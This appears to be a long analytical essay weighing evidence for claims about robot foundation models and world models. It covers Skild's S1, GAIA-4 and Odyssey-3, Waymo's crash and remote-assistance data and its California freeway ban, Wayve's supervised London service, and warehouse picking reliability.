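Because Skild's two models differ only in their prompts, the 57-point gap measures the advantage of a video over a written instruction, not the advantage of broad pre-training, which both models had. This weakens Benaich's use of the experiment as evidence that broader pre-training helps robots with unfamiliar tasks. The language-prompted model had 100,000 hours of pre-training and still scored 9%, so in this test broad pre-training did little for unfamiliar tasks without a video demonstration.

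A video contains more information than a sentence, which Skild offers as an explanation for its result. The instruction "flip the pancake" leaves out the angle of the spatula and the turn of the wrist. Paxton gives the example of putting away the groceries, an instruction that leaves open where the milk goes and which way the labels should face. He thinks the ideal prompt would be a demonstration on the same robot, since it shows how to move at every instant. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) makes a similar argument for long tasks, where a written command often omits the order and timing of the movements.

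A small experiment in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) tests this more directly because the written instruction stayed the same throughout. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, controlled a robot that had to pick up a towel or a notebook. With the instruction alone, it failed all three attempts at each task. When it also had a video of a person doing the task, it succeeded in two out of three. On another task, removing a plug and putting it back, it failed all three attempts with a video of a robot but succeeded twice when it also had a record of the robot's actions. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that a more detailed prompt helps even a model without Skild's special training.

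Extra information cannot be the whole explanation, because at 1,000 hours video scored ten points lower on familiar tasks. Skild AI thinks that a model with little training data overfits to the video, meaning that it relies on incidental details, such as the colour of a bowl, and misses the ones that matter. The model needed far more data to learn to use the video. This part of the experiment supports Benaich best because it shows an ability that grew with pre-training.

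Researchers have struggled for years to build robots that learn from a single human video, and *HOST* (2026) describes the earlier methods as substantially worse than fine-tuning on the task. *Entangle* (2026) attributes this partly to the fact that some policies reduced the demonstration to a task label, so they could recall a behaviour from training but not follow a new procedure. If potting a plant was really absent from S1's training, S1 could not have done it by recalling a trained behaviour.

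The comparison does not include a model given detailed written instructions. Coaching made a large difference to π0.7 on the air fryer task, but Skild does not say how detailed its instructions were. If each was a single sentence for a ten-minute task, a model with step-by-step coaching might have scored well above 9%. S1 could still be more convenient, since a person records the video once and does not have to stand next to the robot.

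It is also unclear how well the language-prompted model understood language. Kira quotes Skild as using the term "Potemkin village" for rivals' models that are made by adding a little robot data to an existing vision-language model. If Skild's baseline was not built on a vision-language model, its 9% may understate what the best VLAs can do when prompted with language.

Skild compares S1 to OpenAI's GPT-3, and describes GPT-2 as a research prototype that lacked the in-context learning of later models. The GPT-3 comparison fits the experiment better than Benaich's label does, because S1 works from an example in its prompt, which was GPT-3's best-known strength. The baseline is the model in the experiment most like GPT-2, since it attempted unfamiliar tasks from an instruction alone and mostly failed. But S1's reliability gives little reason to object to Benaich's more modest label.

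### How unfamiliar were the tasks?

Skild AI says that S1 put old movements in a new order and also made new ones, including digging into soil, pressing a paper filter into a funnel and flipping a pancake. Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, told Wessling (2026), in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, that the flip made the team "so paranoid" that they searched all their "millions of hours" of data for flipping of any kind and found none.

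That is good but limited evidence, because Skild hasn't described how it searched the data. The data could include a robot turning over a slice of bread under another name, a risk that Physical Intelligence acknowledged for π0.7. Generalist was more open about its own test of tool use. Its researchers searched descriptions of 1.9 million scenes and showed the closest matches next to the result, so readers could judge how similar they were.

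Skild does acknowledge that familiarity is a matter of degree, and it tested two forms of it on a task that S1 knew from a narrow set of recordings. The researchers used five levels of difficulty:

- At level 1, the objects and their positions were the same as in the recordings.
- At level 2, the researchers moved every object by 15 centimetres and turned it by 30 degrees.
- At level 3, they moved the objects by 30 centimetres and turned them by 45 degrees.
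- At level 4, they replaced every object with a different one that has the same use, and changed heights by about 15 centimetres.
- At level 5, they arranged the objects so that the robot had to do half of its actions with the other arm.

At level 5, the language-prompted model's performance fell by up to three times as much as S1's. Skild says this is because a user can show S1 a video that suits the new layout, whereas the other model has to come up with new movements by itself.

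The researchers then kept the training conditions fixed and varied how much the scene differed from the video. S1 coped with moved and replaced objects. It got significantly worse only at level 5, when the plan shown in the video no longer suited the scene. S1 therefore depends on the demonstrator's plan but doesn't simply retrace their path. Someone who moves a robot to the other side of a workbench may need to record a new video.

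Skild also describes cases in which S1 sensibly departed from its video. In one, the video showed a watering can, but the robot had only a cup of water and used that to water the plant. In another, the person in the video dropped an egg too early and made a mess, but the robot did the step neatly. Skild gives no counts for such behaviour, so these cases are anecdotal. The level tests are stronger evidence, but they cover only a familiar task. A test of how S1's score falls as the task itself becomes less familiar would matter more for Benaich's claim, but Skild has not published one.

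### How much training does one video replace?

To compare the video with teleoperated demonstrations, Skild fine-tuned the language-prompted model on the unfamiliar tasks, using between 1 and 2,000 demonstrations. Skild estimates, by interpolating between its measurements, that the model needed about 380 demonstrations to match the 66% that S1 reached with one video. NVIDIA says that recording that many would take a person 50 to 100 hours.

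*Any2Act* (2026), a paper from another group, supports the same conclusion. Its policy, trained on 1.2 million recordings of 10,000 tasks, succeeded in 57.5% of attempts at unfamiliar tasks after a single demonstration. It outperformed VLAs fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations of each task. When the demonstration came from a person or a different robot, the policy's success rate was 74–91% of its rate with demonstrations from its own robot.

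Fine-tuning still works better than prompting with one video when there is enough data. With 2,000 demonstrations, Skild's language-prompted model scored 86% per step, not for the whole task. Recording that many demonstrations would take roughly 260 to 530 hours at NVIDIA's rate, so using one video saves a lot of time on a first attempt, but it doesn't replace training when a customer needs a dependable robot.

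Skild's own work for customers supports this. In *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* (Crow, 2026), co-founder Gupta describes a job in an NVIDIA factory. Skild had collected data for three days to reach 95% accuracy with its previous model, but needed only three hours of data to reach 98.9% with S1. That is a large reduction, but the robot did not learn the job from one video. Gupta did not define "accuracy". If it means the share of attempts that succeed, S1 fails 11 times in a thousand, while Bessemer's partners consider one failure in a thousand acceptable for production.

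A few weeks earlier, Gupta had told The Next Web that he hoped for a model that would become "very, very robust on day zero" from at most one example. S1 is not yet that model, and Skild does not claim it is. Pathak said in August that robotics was not quite at its ChatGPT moment, and that Skild had not had time to scale S1 to humanoids. *Physical Self-Play* (2026), a September post by Skild AI, places S1 at the start of a longer process in which robots go on to improve by trial and error. Skild writes that models like S1 are "capped at human capability" because they learn from people.

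### A company testing its own model

Skild chose the tasks, built the baseline, divided the work into steps and scored the results. Van Weelie notes that there is no technical paper, no error bars, no comparison with another company's model and no way for outsiders to run S1. He calls this the weakest kind of evidence in the field.

His criticism is fair, but some of the problems he raises matter more than others. Even if Skild made only 20 attempts with each model, chance would be very unlikely to produce a 57-point gap, though it could easily move a score by ten points. The choice of tasks is a bigger worry. Potting plants and flipping pancakes are hard to describe and easy to show, so they favour a model that learns from video. Short, plainly worded tasks might have produced a much smaller gap. On familiar tasks at 100,000 hours, the gap was only 7 points.

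The human corrections are another weakness of the experiment. A person who corrects a failed step can leave the plant exactly where the robot needs it for the next step or just somewhere within reach, and this may affect the next score. Skild gives no rules for where to leave the plant and doesn't say whether the people who helped the robot knew which model was running.

Other companies' results make the general finding more believable, although none tests S1. The closest is Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, also from August 2026. After one demonstration, GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59% of attempts at ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. The tasks were far shorter than Skild's, and most of the demonstrations included a record of the movements as well as video. Success rose to 83% when Generalist slightly adjusted the model's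 weights using five minutes of recordings for each task.

GEN-1.5 resembles the early language models in a way that S1 does not. Skild trained S1 from the beginning to follow demonstrations. Generalist AI says it never trained GEN-1.5 to do so, and the ability appeared after eight months of learning to predict what people do next with their hands. If that is right, GEN-1.5 is an exception to Paxton's point that robots usually have to be taught to learn from a prompt. Generalist cannot yet explain why the ability appeared, and it warns that skills learned this way are more brittle than skills learned through fine-tuning.

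## How can world models reduce the demonstrations a robot needs?

S1 and GEN-1.5 can attempt a new task after a single demonstration, but only because their makers first collected enormous numbers of recordings. Benaich sees world models as another way to reduce the training each job needs. Developers can train a policy inside a simulation that a network has learned from video, or build the policy from that network.

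### What a world model predicts

A world model predicts the next observation from past observations and actions. In symbols, it estimates

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

- oₜ is the observation at time t, usually one or more camera images.
- aₜ is the action at time t, such as a turn of the steering wheel.
- p( … | … ) is the probability of what stands before the bar, given what stands after it.

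The output is a probability because one action can have several outcomes. When a robot pushes a cup, the cup might slide or tip over, and the model can generate either result.

A policy does the opposite and chooses an action from the observations. Engineers can connect the policy and the world model in a loop. The policy picks an action, the world model generates the image that would follow, and the policy picks its next action from that image. Researchers call the resulting sequence a rollout. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of GAIA-1, an early driving model from Wayve. GAIA-1 represents camera images as tokens, and a transformer predicts the future tokens one at a time, much as a language model predicts words.

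A world model resembles GPT-2 more closely than a VLA does. In *Introducing Odyssey-2 Max*, Cameron (2026) argues that predicting the next state of the world at scale leads to accurate simulation, just as predicting the next token led to capable language models. Cameron runs Odyssey, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. But training on video prediction does address the shortage of data, because a model can learn without a robot, from the roughly one billion hours of video on the internet.

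But internet video lacks motor commands, so developers add a smaller amount of data that includes actions. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* says the company trained its Cosmos 3 model on 767 million images, 348 million videos and only 8 million samples of actions.

Developers use world models for three purposes:

- To test a policy, they let it act inside the simulation and count its failures. This mainly saves trials on real machines, but it can also show which demonstrations are worth collecting next.
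- To generate training experience, they let the policy practise in the simulation and learn from the results, including accidents that nobody would stage on a real road.
- To supply prior knowledge, they take the trained network itself and teach it to output actions. The robot may then need fewer demonstrations because the network already knows something about how objects move.

Some of these uses allow more error than others. If a simulated road is slippery when the real one is dry, a test in that simulation gives the wrong result. The same mistake may be harmless in a network used as a starting point, because later training on a real machine can correct it.

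### Why long predictions go wrong

In a rollout, each generated image becomes part of the input for the next one, so errors carry over. Suppose the model misplaces a robot's gripper by up to ε at every step, and any error already present is multiplied by L from one step to the next. After n steps, the error is at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

In an invented case with ε = 1 millimetre and ten steps per second, a ten-second rollout has 100 steps. If L is 1, the errors add up to at most 10 centimetres. If L is 1.05, they can reach 2.6 metres, and if L is 0.9, they stay below 1 centimetre.

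L depends on the situation as well as the model. A ball that rolls into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it started, so small errors disappear. For a cup on the edge of a table, a millimetre's difference in position can determine whether it falls.

The model also trains mostly on real images, but during a rollout it predicts from images it has generated. If it generates a slightly blurred gripper, that image differs slightly from the ones it trained on, which makes the next image worse. The model also has to account for changes that happen out of view. Odyssey's *The Dawn of a World Simulator* gives the example of someone who starts running a bath and leaves the room for several minutes. To predict what the person finds on returning, the model has to keep track of the water while no camera shows it.

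Google DeepMind's Genie 4, a world model that users can explore and steer in real time (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026), gives an idea of the current limits. It keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor, according to gen-ai.news' *Google’s Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds* (2026). Some tasks in Skild's experiment last five times as long. A consistent scene can also be wrong, for instance if a cup stays on a table when it should have fallen.

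One way to limit errors is to keep predictions short. π0.7's world model predicts only a few seconds ahead and then starts again from real camera images, so errors have little time to grow.

Short predictions don't help when the action is unfamiliar to the model. In *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, Wang, Chou and colleagues offer an online demonstration of a world model for two-armed robots. They warn that "the cloth will look strange" if visitors push the arms outside the range of the training data. Driving data has a similar gap, since recordings of competent drivers contain few crashes. A world model may therefore be least accurate in the situations that safety tests most need to cover.

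### How GAIA-4 tests a driver

GAIA-4, the latest of Wayve's world models for driving, turns a recorded drive into a closed-loop simulation, in which the AI driver's actions change what it sees next. In an open-loop test, engineers play back the recording and compare the AI's choices with the human driver's. If the AI keeps steering slightly too far left, the recording still shows the car in the middle of its lane, whereas in a closed-loop simulation the car drifts towards the kerb and the AI has to respond.

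Wayve developed its GAIA world models in stages. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model that generates video for several cameras at once. Engineers control the scene by specifying the car's motion, the other road users, the surroundings and the road layout. GAIA-3 followed in December 2025. According to *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026), it could replay a real drive with a different path for the car while keeping the rest of the scene consistent. In GAIA-4, the AI driver determines the car's path as it steers and brakes.

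The main benefit is that engineers can reuse rare events. If a child once ran into the road in front of a Wayve car, engineers can run every later version of the AI driver through a simulation of that event. Waymo uses its own world model in a similar way. Waymo (2026) shows a simulation that starts as a replay of a real event, then switches to generated camera and lidar (laser-ranging) images as the car avoids a vehicle going the wrong way. The company said its software had driven billions of miles in virtual worlds and nearly 200 million on real roads.

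A simulation based on a recording has less data to work from the further the AI driver departs from the original route. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a paper about a rival simulator, says that systems which reconstruct recorded scenes look realistic but struggle with new or fast-changing ones. If a van hid a side street from the cameras, the recording doesn't show what was there. A generative model like GAIA can fill the gap with a plausible guess.

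### False collisions

GAIA-4 has a more specific restriction, which Benaich mentions in his essay. Other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the AI driver does.

A recording might show two cars travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), one 20 metres behind the other. The driver in front brakes for a red light, slowing by 3 metres per second every second, and the driver behind does the same one second later. The second car therefore travels 15 metres further than the first before it stops, which leaves 5 metres between them.

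In the simulation, the AI driver detects the light earlier and starts braking three seconds before the human did. The car behind keeps going at full speed for another four seconds because that is what it did in the recording. After t seconds, it has gained ½ × 3 × t² metres on the car in front. This reaches 20 metres after about 3.7 seconds, and the car behind hits the AI's car at a relative speed of roughly 40 km/h. On a real road, the driver behind would have seen the brake lights and stopped 5 metres short, as before.

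The simulation therefore shows a collision that the AI driver would not have caused. This can happen even when the difference in timing is small. If the AI brakes as hard as the human but starts a third of a second earlier, it stops 5 metres sooner, which uses up the whole gap.

Recorded traffic can also hide real danger. If a driver in the recording slowed down to let the human merge, that driver will slow down in the simulation too, even if the AI doesn't signal or merges much more aggressively. The manoeuvre then looks safe, although another driver might not have made room.

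Engineers can reduce the number of false collisions by ignoring those in which another car hits the AI's car from behind, but this would also hide real collisions that the AI causes by braking hard for no reason. False collisions are a more serious problem if engineers use the simulation for training. A policy that loses points for every collision would learn to brake when the recorded human braked, even when braking earlier would be safer.

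Replayed traffic is still good enough for many tests. For example, if the AI has to stop for a parked lorry and the road behind is empty, no other driver needs to react. Replayed traffic also shows what real drivers did, whereas simulating reactive traffic requires a second model to predict what drivers would do, and that model can be wrong too.

### Do simulated results predict real ones?

Benaich cites no comparison between GAIA-4's results and driving on real roads. The nearest evidence is about its predecessor, GAIA-3. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says that tests in GAIA-3 closely mirrored real-world results in early studies. The same article says GAIA-3 cut the rejection rate for synthetic tests fivefold, which presumably means engineers discarded far fewer generated scenes. Both claims come from Wayve, and the first is qualitative.

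To check a simulator properly, engineers would test several versions of an AI driver both in simulation and on the road. A simulator can be useful even if its failure rates are wrong. If three versions fail 2%, 4% and 6% of the time on the road and 4%, 8% and 12% of the time in simulation, the simulator overstates the failure rates but still ranks the versions correctly. A company could use it to choose between versions, but not to tell a regulator how safe its cars are. False collisions are worrying because they could change the ranking. They penalise a driver that brakes early more than one that copies the human's timing, so the more cautious version might come last.

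According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, it is an open question how much generating photorealistic video improves a car's planning, rather than just providing extra training data.

Two projects outside Wayve and Odyssey have taken policies from simulation to real roads. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) comes from comma.ai, which makes a driver-assistance device. Careful drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so they rarely show how to get back, which is a well-known weakness of learning from demonstrations. To fix this, the researchers let the policy drive in a simulator, make its own mistakes and practise correcting them.

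Training the policy also requires the right response to each mistake, which no human had demonstrated. The researchers had the world model predict that response. They gave the model information about where the recorded driver ended up a moment later, so that the predicted path led back to the driver's real path.

The policy learned to drive without any hand-written driving rules, and the researchers tested it both in simulation and in comma.ai's driver-assistance system. This is good evidence that practice in a world model can carry over to a real machine. It is weaker evidence that the world model must be learned, because the researchers also succeeded with a simpler simulator that shifts recorded images to match the car's new position. Letting the policy make and correct mistakes may matter more than how the images are made. A driver-assistance system also has a person ready to take over,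 so it has to meet a lower standard than a driverless car.

World Engine, a research system for training self-driving cars, addresses the problem of traffic that never changes its behaviour. According to a newsletter summary by the researcher kashyap7x, it reconstructs scenes from recorded drives and trains a first policy on expert demonstrations. A "behavior world model" then generates rare events, such as another car cutting in or nearly hitting the AI's car. The policy practises on these events by reinforcement learning, trying different actions and learning from a score.

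The resulting policy drove 200 kilometres in Shanghai without manual intervention, including through roadworks, rain and poor light. This is encouraging, but the distance is short enough that the true intervention rate could plausibly be as high as one every 67 kilometres. It's also impossible to tell from the drive alone how much the simulated practice helped, since that requires a comparison with the same policy before the practice.

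### How Odyssey-3 turns video into control

Odyssey-3 is a better match for Benaich's claim about pre-training, because the world model becomes part of the policy. It launched on 8 October (Popa, 2026, *Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base*), the same day as Benaich's report. It has 14 billion parameters (송, 2026, *오디세이, 영상으로 학습한 월드모델 하나로 로봇팔·휴머노이드·자동차까지 움직인다*), nearly three times as many as π0.7.

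*Odyssey-3 基础世界模型登场* (杨, 2026) describes the design as an autoregressive diffusion transformer. "Autoregressive" means that the model generates a scene piece by piece and uses each piece as input for the next. It makes each piece from random noise, as π0 does with movements. If a user moves the camera or triggers an event, the model adjusts what it generates next.

Odyssey argues that a machine should gain a general understanding of the world before it learns a specific task. During pre-training, the model learns from large amounts of visual data to predict how scenes change. It then learns to control a particular machine from a much smaller set of recordings in which the actions are known.

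Black Forest Labs, another of Benaich's investments, has published a model that follows a similar recipe. Its *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that started as a generator of video, images and audio and was then trained on video and actions together. Researchers call this a world action model, meaning one that predicts both what the cameras will show next and which movement leads there.

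This might save demonstrations because the robot has less to learn from them. A network that can already predict what a hand closing around a cup looks like mainly has to learn which motor commands produce that motion, and those commands are much the same for a cup, a bottle or a jar. A policy without this knowledge has to learn both what a successful grasp looks like and which commands produce it from the same demonstrations.

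A VLA also starts with knowledge from the web, but it has learned to connect pictures with words. Jeff Hawke, Odyssey's co-founder and a founding engineer at Wayve, says in Air Street Press' *From driving the world to dreaming it* that his company wants "a representation that is richer than language". A video of someone pouring a glass of water shows how far they tilted the jug, which a caption may leave out.

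### What "tens of hours" covered

Given tens of hours of robot demonstrations, Odyssey-3 completed tasks with robot arms. Neither Popa nor Benaich says which tasks these were, how many there were, how often the arms succeeded or what baseline they were compared with. If each demonstration lasts 30 seconds, 30 hours would contain 3,600 of them, which would be a lot for one task but very few for a hundred.

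Tens of hours of demonstrations is a fairly normal amount for adapting a model to a job. π0 needed roughly as much, but only after training on about 10,000 hours of teleoperation. If Odyssey-3's arms really learned from visual pre-training and tens of hours of demonstrations alone, they needed far fewer demonstrations overall because they skipped that earlier stage.

Popa reports similar results for other machines:

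- Odyssey drove a car on real roads in India with a policy trained on about 20 hours of data. Popa doesn't give the distance or the number of times a person had to take over.
- Flexion, a humanoid robot company, built policies on Odyssey-3. Odyssey says they coped with changes in lighting that made the baselines fail, but the baselines are not named.
- The model guided drones indoors and played Grand Theft Auto V. Games are a much easier setting for collecting data, because a computer can record every button press and a crash costs nothing.

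The range is impressive for one model, as GPT-2's was, but these results don't show how often it fails. By December, more than ten physical AI companies had licensed the model, according to 송. This shows commercial interest, but a company may license a model only to try it out.

### The missed grasps

Odyssey's robot arms recovered from missed grasps although the demonstrations included no such recoveries. Benaich concludes that physical AI "may need fewer demonstrations of every situation it could encounter". Black and colleagues had argued that robots need messy recordings to learn to recover, so a model that doesn't need them would save a lot of work.

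A less exciting explanation is that the scene after a missed grasp often looks much like the moment before a normal one, with the cup still standing on the table next to an open or half-closed gripper. A policy that checks its cameras again will tend to reach for the cup, as the demonstrations do at that point, without needing to detect the failure.

A harder test would be to knock the cup over, so that the robot has to pick it up at an angle not shown in any demonstration. Researchers could also train two policies on the same demonstrations, one with visual pre-training and one without, and move the cup away at the last moment in a fixed number of attempts with each. If the pre-trained policy recovered far more often, the improvement could be attributed to the world model. Popa and Benaich report no such comparison and no count of recoveries, so the result is promising but anecdotal.

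### Benchmarks for prediction and control

Odyssey-3 was tested on two benchmarks that measure how well it generates video, not how well it controls a robot. In one of them, Physics-IQ Verified, a model continues videos of real physics experiments in areas such as fluids, solid objects and magnetism. The larger version, Odyssey-3 Pro, scored 66.1, which the company says is the highest reported on that leaderboard.

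Popa notes that the score uses the best of eight attempts at each experiment. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can produce the right outcome at all. But a robot doesn't know in advance which of eight predictions is right, so its predictions are likely to be less accurate than the score indicates.

The model came first in three of four categories on WorldMark, which Odyssey ran itself. 杨 lists the three as stylised first-person, stylised third-person and realistic third-person scenes, with scores between 76.3 and 79.0. The fourth must be realistic first-person scenes, which are closest to what a robot's camera sees.

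Other developers offer more direct evidence for building policies from video models. NVIDIA says its research shows that world action models adapt to new robots with fewer demonstrations than VLAs. Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Action set a record success rate on RoboLab-120, a leaderboard for robot policies, with less than half the parameters of the best previous open model. Both companies sell or promote the technology they describe, but Black Forest Labs has released its model's weights, so outside researchers can test it on their own robots.

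Contact with objects may limit how much any of these models can learn from video alone. A robot arm has to press, squeeze and pull objects, while a car normally touches only the road. Video of a hand holding an egg doesn't show how hard the fingers are pressing. Wang and colleagues therefore designed their simulator, which is meant for both training and testing robots, to take touch signals as well as images. It runs at more than 50 frames per second on a single consumer graphics card, fast enough for a policy to practise in real time. The touch signals have to come from sensors on real machines, so they can't be taken from the internet.

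## Where are robots and driverless cars doing paid work?

A demonstration only has to work once, but a customer who pays by the month needs a robot that works on every shift. Deployments differ most in how much help the machine gets from people:

- In unsupervised service, nobody sits or stands beside the machine, though staff may help from a distance. Waymo's taxis work this way.
- In paid work with interventions, a customer pays for the result and people on site step in when the robot gets stuck. Most AI-controlled robots in warehouses and factories probably belong here.
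- In a pilot, a person stays with the machine and can take over at any moment. Wayve's taxis in London are an example.

### Waymo's miles and rides

Benaich's headline figure of 220 million driverless miles was six months old when he published it. It matches Waymo's total through March 2026, reported in the company's June safety update, *From the road* (2026). By the end of June, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, 89% of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, puts the pace in late November at 6 million miles a week, up from about 3.9 million in the spring. Even at the spring pace, the total would have passed 350 million by the end of November.

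FutureSearch estimates that Waymo now provides between 550,000 and 700,000 rides a week. Waymo was providing more than 400,000 a week in February, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, and it announced 500,000 in late March. It has not given a higher figure since, although it grew from 11 cities in April to 15 by late October.

More than half of these rides take place in California, where Waymo has to report to a state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from the regulator's data that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the previous peak in April.

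Some of the miles are unpaid. Between July and September, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Some empty driving is unavoidable because a taxi has to reach its next passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may also have grown faster than demand, or that the cars may have been preparing for new areas.

The California data also include the best public figure on how often driverless cars need help. Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about 1,760 times a day. That is roughly 4 times per 100 rides, or once every 206 miles. The total presumably includes both quick questions about a blocked lane and cars that could not continue. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the number of requests will grow with the fleet unless the software improves.

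### How Waymo compares its crashes with human drivers'

Waymo's latest comparison covers all 271.3 million miles. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences that the company publishes.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% |
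| An airbag going off in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% |

The count of Waymo's own crashes comes from reports that the company must file with the federal road safety agency, which cover even minor contact. The count includes crashes no matter who caused them.

To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo's researchers take police records of passenger-car crashes in the counties where Waymo operates and divide them by the miles people drive there, excluding freeways. They then adjust for where in each city the taxis drive. For example, if people have four crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, they average 1.6 crashes per million miles. If Waymo does four-fifths of its driving downtown, the fair figure for comparison is 3.4, because a person who drove Waymo's routes would crash more often than average.

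The researchers also correct for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. A federal estimate puts these at 32% of all injury crashes, so they divide the police figure by 0.68. This correction favours Waymo, but without it Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

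The 95% figure rests on about three crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even the low end would be a large improvement on the average driver, although that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo acknowledges it cannot yet calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

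The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A likely reason is that a careful driver can avoid entering an intersection at the wrong moment but can do little about a car coming from behind.

Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the human figures come from the same areas, but the result may not carry over to a rural road or a snowy city. Waymo publishes the underlying data, and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed journals, so outsiders can check the work. None of the robot companies in Benaich's essay has published anything comparable.

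### The freeway ban

The comparison leaves out human driving on freeways, where Waymo has had its most public failures. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state starting 11 November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on US 101. The next day, another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo says the US 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, but the department called the company's freeway driving an imminent hazard to public safety.

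Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May after its cars drove into construction zones. It filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles to try to fix the problem, and restarted the rides in late July. After the November ban, it paused freeway rides in every city. FutureSearch says Waymo then filed further recalls covering 4,488 vehicles.

A fleet of driverless cars can have a very low average crash rate and still have a dangerous weakness in one situation. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so they all share that weakness. Three Waymo cars, for example, entered the same closure. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver will often get it right.

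### Is Waymo evidence for Benaich's claim?

Waymo's own account of its success only partly supports Benaich. In an August 2026 interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, argued that safe driverless cars take more than better AI. Waymo had tried "end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network takes in sensor data and outputs steering commands, and found that these alone could not meet its safety standard at its scale. He said that even the best AI models still make things up, and that a car cannot start over after a mistake.

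Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what the company adds to its neural networks:

- Lidar measures the shape of the surroundings, and radar tracks speed and works in fog and heavy rain. Cameras read signs and traffic lights.
- Detailed maps provide what the car should expect on each road, so the onboard computer can concentrate on what has changed.
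- A separate safety system checks every path the driving software proposes against traffic laws and physical limits, and can reject it.

All of this engineering serves one job. A language model can attempt a new task without it, and a company that wanted robots to do a hundred different jobs could hardly build separate maps and limits for each.

Waymo relies more on broad training than it used to. It once had a separate model for each function, such as detecting pedestrians or recognising a green light, but has since merged them into a few large foundation models, which it says benefit from the same scaling laws as language models. It also uses a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, to interpret unusual scenes. Waymo says such models are too slow to control a car in real time, so this one passes hints to a faster system. The two-part robot models from Google DeepMind and NVIDIA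 have a similar design.

Waymo's example of how these hints help is a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash. Police were also managing traffic in the Interstate 280 incident, and the car responded incorrectly. Broad training evidently helps cars handle rare events, but not yet dependably.

Thirumalai has a commercial reason for his view. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry and regulators to adopt would favour a company with a head start of more than 15 years, but adds that rapid progress in AI could still open a faster route. Waymo's competitors have an equally strong reason to say that a shortcut exists, and they lack Waymo's hundreds of millions of driverless miles.

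### Wayve's different bet

Wayve, in which Benaich has invested, builds the kind of end-to-end system that Waymo considers insufficient. Its AI driver does not use high-definition maps or hand-written rules, according to Just Auto. The company says it can adapt the software to different cars and sensors, which would let it sell to carmakers as well as taxi services.

Wayve (2026) said in its February funding announcement that it had driven "zero-shot" in more than 500 cities across Europe, North America and Japan within a year. Zero-shot normally means the system had no training specific to the place. This resembles GPT-2 much more than Waymo's record does, because one model attempted hundreds of unfamiliar cities. The comparison also applies to the weaknesses, since the number of cities doesn't measure how well the car drove or how often a person had to take over.

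Wayve and Uber launched a paid service in London on 3 September 2026 with fewer than 20 cars, according to Reuters' *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (2026). Passengers who order an ordinary Uber may get a Wayve-powered Ford at no extra cost. A licensed operator rides along to monitor the car, and Wayve (2026) calls the current rides "supervised". The companies say fully driverless rides will follow but have given no date.

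Wayve's other plans also keep a person in charge for now. It intends to put supervised software into consumer cars from 2027 and to operate with Uber in twelve markets, starting with London.

Waymo and Wayve offer a rough comparison of approaches to the same job. Wayve has shown that its system can drive in hundreds of cities, while Waymo has shown that its cars are reliable in 15. Wayve's London service is only three months old, so its small size doesn't prove that the approach fails. The service would be much stronger evidence for Benaich's view if Wayve removed the operators and published crash rates as good as Waymo's.

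### What reliability means in a warehouse

Picking is one of the simplest paid jobs for a robot arm. The arm moves items from one container to another hundreds of times an hour, and if it drops something like a box of toothpaste, it can usually try again.

Sereact, another of Benaich's investments, makes software for this job. xBerry, in *Skild Brain, $13,500 Humanoids, and a NASDAQ Ticker*, reports that Sereact's system has made a billion picks in customers' warehouses, with one failure per 53,000 picks. xBerry is a software firm and cites press coverage of Sereact's fundraising, so the figures probably come from Sereact.

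Suppose a robot makes 600 picks an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to sort out each failure.

| Success rate | Failures per hour | Average time between failures | Robots one person could look after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 1 minute | 2 |
| 99% | 6 | 10 minutes | 20 |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 200 |
| 99.998% (1 failure in 53,000) | 0.011 | 88 hours | 10,600 |

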